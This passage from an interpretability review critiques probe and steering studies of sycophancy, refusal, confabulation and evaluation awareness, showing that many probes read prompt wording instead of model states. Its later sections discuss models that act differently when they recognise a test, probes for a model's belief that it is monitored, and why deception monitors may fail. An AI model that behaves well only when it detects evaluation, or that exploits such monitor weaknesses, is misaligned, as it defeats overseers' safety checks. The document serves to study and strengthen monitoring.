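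A developer who only wants predictions should therefore leave the reasoning in. A researcher who claims that the probe reads a hidden state must show that it detects something the text doesn't reveal. Filtering out tokens the model has already read doesn't fully show this, because later activations still carry information about them, and a high score could still come from the text. Deleting the text and rerunning the model may change the model's state. Giving the same text to a strong text classifier avoids both problems.

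Model organisms don't need filtering, but the training that creates them may change the activations in other ways. Cooney and colleagues suspected this when their "Did you lie?" probe did worse on fine-tuned models.

### What steering can show

Defenders of probes have a reply to all of this. If a direction only tracked the words of the prompt, they argue, changing the activations along it shouldn't change what the model does. Researchers test this by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h while the model is writing:

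h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. In the factual and opinion study, steering changed Gemma's rate of sycophancy by 64 to 82 percentage points between the extreme values of α. This is good evidence that the direction affects replies, but not that it represents sycophancy.

A probe can be very accurate and still steer badly. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained a 99.6% accurate probe on the main activations of Gemma-3-4B. Steering with it barely changed how often the model abandoned correct answers (41.2% compared with 40.7%). Steering selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, lowered the rate to 34.4%.

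An example from the paper's data suggests why accuracy was so high. It gives two possible second answers to the same conversation, which is the right kind of comparison. But in one the assistant apologises and says the user is "absolutely correct", while in the other it says "I understand your doubt, but actually", so a probe can separate them by their phrasing.

Different directions can also have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a vector made from sycophantic and honest answers with vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, which other researchers had made without any data on sycophancy. It measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion. On average, the role vectors had 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B.

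The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. They still reduced sycophancy, so this effect doesn't prove that a direction represents sycophancy. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced the measure on average, and the role vectors' reductions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than that average.

### Agreement with true statements

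Steering with a direction that represents sycophancy should not reduce justified agreement. Dual-stance testing checks this by including true opinions, such as that the Earth is round. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* computed a direction from the difference between prompts that drew disagreement and those that drew agreement. Steering with it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. Agreement with settled facts also fell, by 14% on one calculation and 20% on another. With the neutral prompt and weaker steering, this agreement fell from 100% to 70%.

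The direction therefore isn't specific to sycophancy. It could push the model towards disagreement in general, with a stronger effect on claims about cats and dogs than on claims about the shape of the Earth. It could also make the model represent the user's statement as false, because some of the prompts that led it to disagree contained false claims.

The study also argues that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently, because their activations lie in different subspaces (sets of directions that capture most of the variation in each group). These subspaces overlapped less than those of random halves of the data. But the activations come from the end of the prompt, so repeated trials of a prompt all give the same vector. A random split puts copies of the same prompt in both halves, whereas the real split separates prompts about cats and coffee from prompts about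 vaccines and the Moon landing. Item identity could therefore explain the lower overlap.

When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen with their sycophancy vector, the model still gave the correct fact in response to all eight true and eight false claims they tested, which favours a more specific representation. The sample is small, and the check would miss a model that becomes less willing to agree but still gets the fact right.

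Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguished sycophantic agreement with false claims from genuine agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but about 0.07 by layer 25. In the middle layers, their probes separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97. A reply that agrees is sycophantic exactly when the user's claim is false, so a probe could reach this AUROC by detecting false claims.

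Their steering results are also less decisive than they look, because a single direction for agreement would have produced the same pattern. Adding the sycophantic direction raised agreement with false claims and hardly changed agreement with true ones, but the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every true claim, so that rate had little room to rise. Subtracting the genuine direction lowered agreement with true claims and hardly changed agreement with false ones, but the unsteered model agreed with almost no false claims, so that rate had little room to fall. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation also holds on harder tests without the filter for what the model knows, where this explanation is weaker.

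### Removing the direction

Steering tests whether a push along a direction is sufficient to change behaviour. The necessity check tests whether the model needs the direction, by removing the part of the activation that lies along it. If ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

An experimenter applied this check to two sycophancy directions for Llama-3, one from a difference of means and one from logistic regression. Both detected sycophancy with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and both steered it. Removing the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic regression direction had no detectable effect.

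The difference of means isn't always the better choice. For refusal in Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-means direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. After the experimenter removed the largest source of variation within each class and recomputed the direction, removing the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The running example, where the probe was w = d + 0.8 (P − A) plus noise, explains why. If the confound makes up most of w, removing w deletes mostly the confound and leaves most of d in place.

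*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test necessity, because a model may store the same information along several directions and the behaviour can survive the loss of one. In the paper's experiments on simple formal languages, removing one direction was enough on one task, but on another, some layers required removing several. Later layers might also rebuild information removed from an earlier one. If the behaviour survives, the result is therefore inconclusive, and the researcher should train a new probe after the removal to see whether the information is still there.

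Passing the check shows that the model uses something along the direction, but that something could be agreement in general rather than sycophancy. Telling the two apart requires dual-stance testing.

### Which parts of a probe affect behaviour

Even when a direction affects behaviour, much of what the probe reads may not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUROC of 0.98 on factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, out of a much larger set. With fᵢ for the strength of feature i and dᵢ for its direction, the probe's score is approximately

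w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features twice, once by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how much the probe responds to a feature, and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

- Features near the top of both lists: 13% of answers with 16 features removed and 27% with 54.
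- The same number of features from the probe's list alone: about 6%.
- Random features: about 1%.

The features found only on the probe's list moved the probe's score much more than the shared features did, but they changed fewer answers. The probe's direction still affects the model's answers, since removing all of it changed 18% of them. Choosing features by both how strongly they were active and their weight in the probe also worked well, changing 17.6% of answers.

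The changes didn't make the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement was true. This result concerns a truth probe, but a sycophancy direction could also affect how readily a model says yes without representing deference to the user.

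### A test that would separate the explanations

Comparing replies that agree with the user to replies that don't, with the question and user opinion held the same, would settle this. Aamir and Bin Adil come close to this comparison. They challenged each answer with four scripted objections and used the questions on which the model gave in to some objections but not others (48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40 for Llama-3.2-1B). They averaged the within-question differences in activations to get a direction, then tested it on held-out questions.

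In a pilot with 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on its own training data and 0.53 on held-out questions. With the full data, the held-out AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the 0.70 the researchers had required in advance. The same procedure perfectly detected whether a prompt contained an objection, so the code works, although that task is much easier.

A higher score wouldn't have shown whether the probe read agreement or the words around it, either. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had only one answer, and prompts for the same question differed only in the objection's wording. Llama gave in to an emotional objection 52% of the time and to simple doubt 38% of the time, so a probe could score a little higher by recognising the objection.

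Random sampling removes this problem. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose questions that the model usually answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer.
2. Add a user's wrong opinion, keep the whole prompt fixed, and sample perhaps 50 replies.
3. Keep the prompts that draw both agreement and disagreement.
4. Read the activations after the model has begun to reason but before it states a position.
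5. Train on some questions and compute the within-item AUROC on others.
6. Give a text classifier the prompt and the same part of the reply, and compute its within-item AUROC too.

Step 4 matters because all the replies have the same activation at the end of the prompt, while a reply that opens with "You're right" has already revealed its label. The dual-stance prompts are unsuitable because they ask for YES or NO first, which reveals the label immediately. Duszenko's conversations are better suited because he has already sampled many continuations from the same point in the reasoning. A probe would have to read a token some way into each continuation, after the continuations have begun to differ.

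If the probe clearly beats the text classifier, it detects something about the individual reply that the classifier can't easily extract from the words so far. To find out whether this is sycophancy or just agreement, the researcher can repeat the test with users who are right. The questions must be hard enough that the model sometimes rejects a true claim, which it would seldom do for 18 − 12 = 6. If the probe separates agreement from disagreement just as well when the user is right, it detects agreement rather than sycophancy.

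## Do refusal probes read the decision or the request?

Refusal is easier to label than sycophancy because a reader can usually tell from a reply whether the model declined, but it is harder to separate from the prompt. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe that detects harmful requests also predicts refusals, even if it carries no information about the model's decision.

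### Labels that nearly coincide

Suppose a researcher collects 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and the model refuses 98% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests scores every harmful request 1 and every harmless one 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for refusal is

0.98² + ½ (2 × 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.98

Harmfulness and refusal disagree on only 20 of the 1,000 requests, and only those 20 can show which of the two a probe detects.

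The dataset a request comes from often coincides with both the request's harmfulness and the model's decision to refuse, because researchers tend to take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They commonly pair AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, and most Alpaca prompts don't. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a classifier that checks only the punctuation can separate the two almost perfectly.

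Probes that compare two kinds of refusal can still read the request instead of the decision. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) trained probes to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones. The paper cautions that the separation in early layers may reflect surface differences between the requests, since the two kinds came from different data sets.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

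In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes for harmful requests depend on such surface differences. Their labels record whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from single words or short word sequences, scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%.

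The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Next, GPT-4o reworded these harmless versions. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Model | Harmful collection | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Reworded rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
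| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

With Dolly, another harmless collection, the probe's accuracy on AdvBench for Gemma fell from 100% to 27.5%. The rewrites are all harmless, so the probe wrongly flagged 72.5% of them.

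Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on the phrasing of the request, because accuracy recovered once the phrasing changed. They conclude that the probes also rely on trigger words, because they raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process".

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the fall. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which a model might take for a spelling mistake. Overlap with the training prompts may also have contributed. HarmBench has 200 prompts, so a 20% test split would hold out about 40, but the accuracies on its rewrites are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if the test used all 200. Most of the rewrites would then closely resemble a prompt that the probe had learned to call harmful, and recognising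 that prompt would lower the probe's score instead of raising it.

The recovery on reworded prompts also needs a control, because a probe that classifies all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would do well on them. Testing the probes on reworded versions of the harmful originals would provide one. The probes did miss most harmful requests from new collections. One probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained with a different harmful collection, detected none of the HarmBench prompts and 1.2% of the AdvBench prompts.

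When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the requests in each of four collections. The probes' failures therefore don't show that the models lack a concept of harm. The probes learned easier cues from their training data instead.

### Probes on models that no longer refuse

Llorente-Saguer got much better results on new collections. After removing the final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer computed directions from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 small models. The test data also included two new harmful collections and a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The best method had a mean AUROC of 0.982.

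The two studies may not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, which can drop sharply at a fixed threshold even if the ranking of requests stays intact. Llorente-Saguer also took the maximum activation over all the request's tokens instead of using only the last token, and made the test easier by including more AdvBench and Alpaca prompts in the test data.

The 12 models come from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-trained version, and a version that other people had altered to stop it refusing. In every family, the probe's AUROC on the altered version was within 0.003 of its AUROC on the instruction-trained one. If the probe had been reading a decision to refuse, it should have done much worse on the altered models, which had largely stopped refusing, so it must be reading the request.

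A probe that reads the request is useful for a monitor that has to catch harmful requests however the model responds. But training a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests gives a researcher no evidence that it reads the model's decision to refuse.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To separate the harmfulness label from the refusal label, researchers need cases where the two disagree. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations for these requests with those for two reference groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones.

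They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models add formatting markers after the request.

| Requests | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

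The activations group by harmfulness at the first token and by the model's response at the second. The accepted and refused requests differ, so their wording could still explain the grouping at the second token. For example, the harmful requests that the model accepts may be milder than those it refuses. But these accepted requests were closer to the harmful group a few tokens earlier, so mildness would have to matter only at the later token.

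Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, because a direction can change a great deal with the token position it is computed from, even when the labels stay the same. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the tokens of the request and another from the end of the prompt, using the same harmful and harmless labels for both. The two directions were about 73° apart, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests at the other's position with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

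Steering provides better evidence. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. They appended a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

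So the harmfulness direction seems to change how the model assesses the request. The refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is also a refusal word. In comments on a blog post about the work, the researchers accepted that this direction may directly produce refusal words. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept.

### The topic or the reason for refusing

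Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as a missing capability or a question too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Each direction is the difference between the model's average activations, just before it replies, on 32 prompts that call for refusal and on 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them raised the refusal rate similarly, but the reasons the model gave depended on the direction.

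The categories also differ in subject matter, so the directions might represent topics. To check, the researchers had a language model label the topic of every prompt and grouped the labels into 18 subjects. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The researchers conclude that topic alone can't explain the differences between directions.

But subjects that appear in every category can still be unevenly distributed. In the running example, poems and arithmetic both appeared with both labels, and the probe still contained 0.8 (P − A). To rule out topic, the researchers would have to give each category the same mix of subjects.

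In their second check, Joad and colleagues kept the topic fixed. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts of a category to invite a different reason for refusing. They then recomputed the direction, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted the replies that gave the new reason.

| Original prompts | Rewritten to invite | Replies with that reason, unsteered | Replies with that reason, steered |
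|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Missing capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Vague request | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
| Vague request | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing capability | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format | Safety | 26 | 30 |

The rise from 6 to 26 is clear, but the increases of four to seven replies could be chance. The table also compares steering with no steering, so it doesn't show how much difference the rewriting made. To measure that, we would need the counts for directions computed from the original prompts.

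Joad and colleagues infer that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The first row supports this, but the reason also depends on the request. A prompt that asks the model to do something physical gives it a different reason to refuse than one that asks for help with a crime. Evidence that a direction tracks the reason rather than the topic therefore doesn't show that it tracks the model's decision.

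### Refusals and invented answers

The probe that holds up best against text baselines concerns factual questions that a model can't answer, where it either responds that it doesn't know or invents an answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and answered 402 incorrectly.

Such data sets usually have a confound. If they combine well-known facts with events after the training cutoff (the date the model's training data ends), the model gets most of the old questions right and most of the new ones wrong. A probe for correctness can then succeed by detecting whether a question is about a recent event. Simple features of the text alone, such as the year mentioned, identified questions from after the cutoff with 95% accuracy.

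Kazei therefore added 153 obscure questions about older facts, such as who won an Oscar in 1968. The model got two-thirds of them wrong, so a question about an older fact no longer implied a correct answer.

Refusal needed a different correction because the model refused only questions from after the cutoff. Many of its wrong answers were to older questions, so a probe trained to separate refusals from wrong answers could again detect the question's date. Kazei repeated the comparison using only questions from after the cutoff. The model refused 147 of these and got 246 wrong.

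| What the probe predicts | Questions | Best text baseline | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| The same, after the cutoff | 393 | 77.4% | 87.0% | 9.6 |
| Correct or not | 784 | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| The same, before the cutoff | 296 | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 |
| The same, obscure questions only | 153 | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

The refusal gains are about four times the standard deviation between folds, while the correctness gains are within one standard deviation. The refusal gain also grew when the cutoff could no longer help, so the date doesn't explain it.

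The pattern varies between models. The refusal gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which refused nearly all the recent questions it didn't answer correctly. On two other question sets, Llama's probes gained 18 and 25 points for refusal. They also gained 25 and 21 points for correctness, so Qwen's weak correctness result doesn't apply to small models in general.

The gain for Qwen could be smaller than reported. The questions come from 21 template files, and Kazei didn't keep each file in one fold, so near-duplicates can be in both the training and the test data. He argues that this helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but he didn't test it. When a second language model graded the answers, the probe's lead over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. No baseline used a language model to predict refusals from the question, and one might do better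 than word counts.

The probe also seems to detect the first word the model is about to write. It reads the activation immediately before that word, and nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the part of the model that chooses the next token, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as".

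Steering confirmed that the direction affects this opening more than the refusal itself. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, steering towards refusal made 97% of the replies open with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations produced about the same share of final refusals.

A developer could therefore let the model write one token and check whether it begins a refusal. Without steering, all 30 refusals and 3 of 30 wrong answers opened with refusal words. Checking the first token would have given a balanced accuracy of 95% on that small sample, compared with 87% for the probe on all 549 questions. The probe picks up information about the model's response that simple text baselines miss, but the first word of the response appears to contain at least as much.

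### Prompts that a model sometimes refuses

Kazei's model always chose the most probable token, so each question has only one response and one refusal label. The cleanest test would compare refusals with answers to the same prompt, using prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

This test is hard to run on ordinary chat models, because they usually begin to refuse or comply with their first words. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, so a probe can read activations during the reasoning, before the answer shows whether the model refused.

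*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* shows how to find suitable prompts. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi scored the outputs, five from each of five chains per prompt, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then calculated two standard deviations for each prompt:

- The first uses all of the prompt's scores, so it is high if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.
- The second uses only the scores from one chain, averaged over the chains. It is low if each chain leads consistently to one outcome.

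They kept prompts for which the standard deviation across chains was at least 0.43 and the standard deviation within a chain was at most 0.03. Suppose every score is 0 or 1 and all five outputs of a chain agree. The standard deviation across chains is then 0.40 if one chain in five differs from the rest and 0.49 if two differ, so the thresholds select prompts on which the chains split three to two. Each such prompt gives six pairs of chains with opposite outcomes, and a researcher can sample more chains to get more pairs.

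To find where the outcome is settled, the researchers took 32 of these prompts for each of two models. They cut each chain after its first sentence, its second, and so on, and sampled ten continuations from each cut. If all ten end the same way, the text up to the cut has settled the outcome.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's reasoning chains, the variation dropped sharply near the start and often vanished after one sentence. Two opening sentences that meant nearly the same thing could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, the variation declined gradually over the chain. The models also differ in size, so training may not explain the difference.

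Given these results, a probe on the DeepSeek model should read activations at the first sentence or soon after, because most later activations come after the outcome is settled. On GPT-OSS, a researcher could probe several points along the chain to see whether the within-item AUROC rises before the continuations agree.

A text classifier should receive the same sentences as the probe. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model's opening sentences to a second model that had learned from the same larger model, the outcomes were broadly similar. The words of the first sentence therefore carry much of the information about whether these models will refuse, and a probe that reads the sentence's last token could score well within items by recognising those words.

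## How often have published probe results survived these checks?

The fullest reanalysis of published probe results concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety evaluations unreliable, so researchers have tried to detect evaluation awareness in activations. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether it grows with model size. Noël reanalysed the data both had released to check how reliable their results were.

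### Two studies of model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion. Both used a difference-of-means probe, computed from about 200 short questions such as whether the model knows that it is undergoing an evaluation. They then scored it on the 400-item test set from earlier, whose "testing" and "deployment" items differ in format. A model's score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer:

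score = largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

Chaudhary and colleagues found that larger models score higher. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and suspected that those models had seen benchmark questions during training. Manek included Qwen and found no steady increase with size. In Qwen 2.5 the AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models grew. Manek also reported that the best layer was near the end of the network in small models and near the start in large ones.

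### The same tasks in 36 framings

Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, then paired every announcement with every description. He placed the resulting 36 pairs around identical tasks. For each pair, he computed a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored it on the same 400 items.

The table shows three of the 36. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch the session live, and differ only in the deployment framing. The correlation is with the logarithm of model size.

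| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used the first framing, but that it shrinks if they used the third. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

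Four models are very few for a correlation, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. To check whether the trends were due to chance, Noël split the test items into random halves and computed each framing's trend on both. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for using half the items. Each framing's trend is therefore fairly repeatable, but the trends differ between framings.

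The correlations also varied from negative to positive across framings in two other model families, ranging from −0.62 to nearly +1 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to nearly +1 in OLMo-2. But the trend was positive for 67% of framings in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, compared with 58% in Qwen2.5. Awareness might still grow with model size on average, even though testing a single framing isn't enough to show it.

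One objection is that Noël found variation because he deliberately wrote varied framings. He replies that both published correlations lie within the range his framings produce, so the variation is no greater than researchers' own choices could cause. The objection still applies to the exact size of the effect, which would differ with another set of framings.

### Why more test items don't help

Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. Much more came from models responding differently to different framings, so that a framing which ranks one model first may rank it last when the wording changes. The effect on reliability follows from the formula Noël uses:

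reliability = M / (M + F/k + T/n + R/(kn))

- M is the variance between models.
- F is the variance from models responding differently to different framings.
- T is the variance from models responding differently to different sets of tasks.
- R is the remaining variance.
- k is the number of framings, and n is the number of task sets.

Adding tasks shrinks T/n and R/(kn) but not F/k, which shrinks when framings are added. With one framing, the published figures imply that F is about 47 times M, which is why the ceiling given earlier for unlimited tasks is 1/(1 + 47), or about 0.02.

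Noël estimates that a comparison between models needs about nine framings to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common standard. This assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. For the smaller differences he measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings would be enough with his four sets of tasks.

These estimates come from four models and don't carry over exactly to other families. The models' share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. But in all three families, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more variance than the models did.

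Results also depend on details that papers seldom report. Noël ran 12 versions of the method, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in which layers they searched, whether they skipped blank tokens, whether they shortened prompts and how the prompt file marked line breaks. In a separate analysis that included these versions, the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

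### A direction without content

The published scores also need a baseline, because even a meaningless direction scores above zero. The two classes of test items differ so much in format that many directions separate them to some degree, and picking the best of dozens of layers raises the score further.

Noël therefore applied the label swap from the section on held-out items to Manek's training questions, which produced directions with no consistent information about evaluation. He scored these directions in the same way for four Qwen2.5 models. He used both prompt layouts in Manek's code because there was no record of which one had produced the published results. The directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

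For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the control, a set of content-free directions, averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. None of the four models beat this control by two standard deviations with both layouts, and three did so with only one. Which models appeared to have a signal therefore depended on the layout.

A score of 0.190 on these items isn't evidence that the models can recognise a test, because a direction with no content does as well in the control. The control doesn't rule out that they can.

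### What survived the reanalysis

Chaudhary and colleagues claimed that the score rises with model size, and this claim survived Noël's check. Noël estimated how much of each score came from choosing the best layer and subtracted that amount, which lowered the correlation between score and model size from 0.600 to 0.561.

This check was mild, however. Noël did not run the content-free control, which would have meant processing prompts through all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. He also could not test whether other framings would reverse the trend in those models. He found that two of the released files seem to have their layers and items swapped, and the sign of one published size trend depends on which arrangement is correct. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* still cites the trend as a reason to expect that evaluation awareness won't fade.

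The data can't settle Manek's claim that the best layer moves towards the start of the network in larger models. The AUROC is nearly the same over many layers, so small changes in the test items can change which layer scores highest. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the most extreme. Manek reported a shift in Qwen from 97% of the way through the network to 2%, which is larger than either figure and so may well be real.

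The reason for excluding Qwen is also unsettled. Chaudhary and colleagues were suspicious because the small Qwen models scored unusually high, but in Noël's data the small models outscored the large ones under half of the framings. If the models had memorised the benchmark, the small ones should have scored higher under all of them.

### Test format and test context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with casual user requests, so purpose and format always go together. Devbunova added user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, mostly with four answer options. She also added the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark. The probes read the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B.

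The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended label | Usual training data | All four kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual user requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a conversational benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |

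When a prompt's format and purpose disagree, the usual probe classifies it by format. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests. Formal language doesn't either, because the probe classified almost none of the user requests as evaluations after they were rewritten in an academic tone.

However, a question with four answer options looks like a test to people too. A model that recognised tests well might react the same way to the rewritten requests, so the 94.5% doesn't prove that the probe misses evaluation awareness.

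Devbunova concludes that the second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, learned the real difference between evaluation and deployment. The 100% result on dialogue openings makes this doubtful. The first line of an ordinary conversation gives no sign that anyone is testing the model, so the probe has probably learned to recognise which collection the line came from. The rewritten requests also share their subject and label with the originals. If the random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could have scored higher by recognising the subject.

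Removing the cue that sets the condition doesn't settle whether a probe reads the cue or the model's belief. One experimenter trained a probe to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting the tag that marked the user as on the free plan lowered the score to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The experimenter concluded that the probe had read the tag rather than a belief. But the tag was also how the model could infer that it was being monitored, so a probe that read the belief would have dropped to 0.50 as well.

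### Training on text the model didn't write

Researchers also often train probes on responses written by a person or another model, instead of by the model the probe will monitor. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested how well probes for eight behaviours work when the training data differs from the eventual use in this and other ways. When the subject area of the data changed, performance fell most for the deception probes. This suggests that today's deception probes may not work on the text a deployed monitor would read.

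### The retests side by side

The table collects the main retests from this and earlier sections. Decimals are AUROCs, except for the correlation in the first row and the balanced accuracies for clarifying questions. A result "held" if the figure changed by less than 0.05, or five percentage points. It "shrank" if the figure fell by more than that but stayed more than 0.05 above chance, and "failed" if the figure ended within 0.05 of chance or below it.

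If the check is a baseline or control, the table also gives its score. In these cases, the result held if the probe scored at least 0.05 higher on average, failed if the baseline or control scored at least as high as the probe, and shrank otherwise.

| What the probe predicts | Check applied | Original figure | Figure afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness, trend with size | Noël: allowance for choosing the best layer | 0.600 | 0.561 | Held |
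| Evaluation awareness, Qwen2.5-7B | Noël: content-free direction | 0.690 | Control 0.703 to 0.720 | Failed |
| Evaluation awareness, Llama-3.1-8B | Devbunova: user requests in benchmark format | 0.0% wrongly flagged | 94.5% wrongly flagged | Failed |
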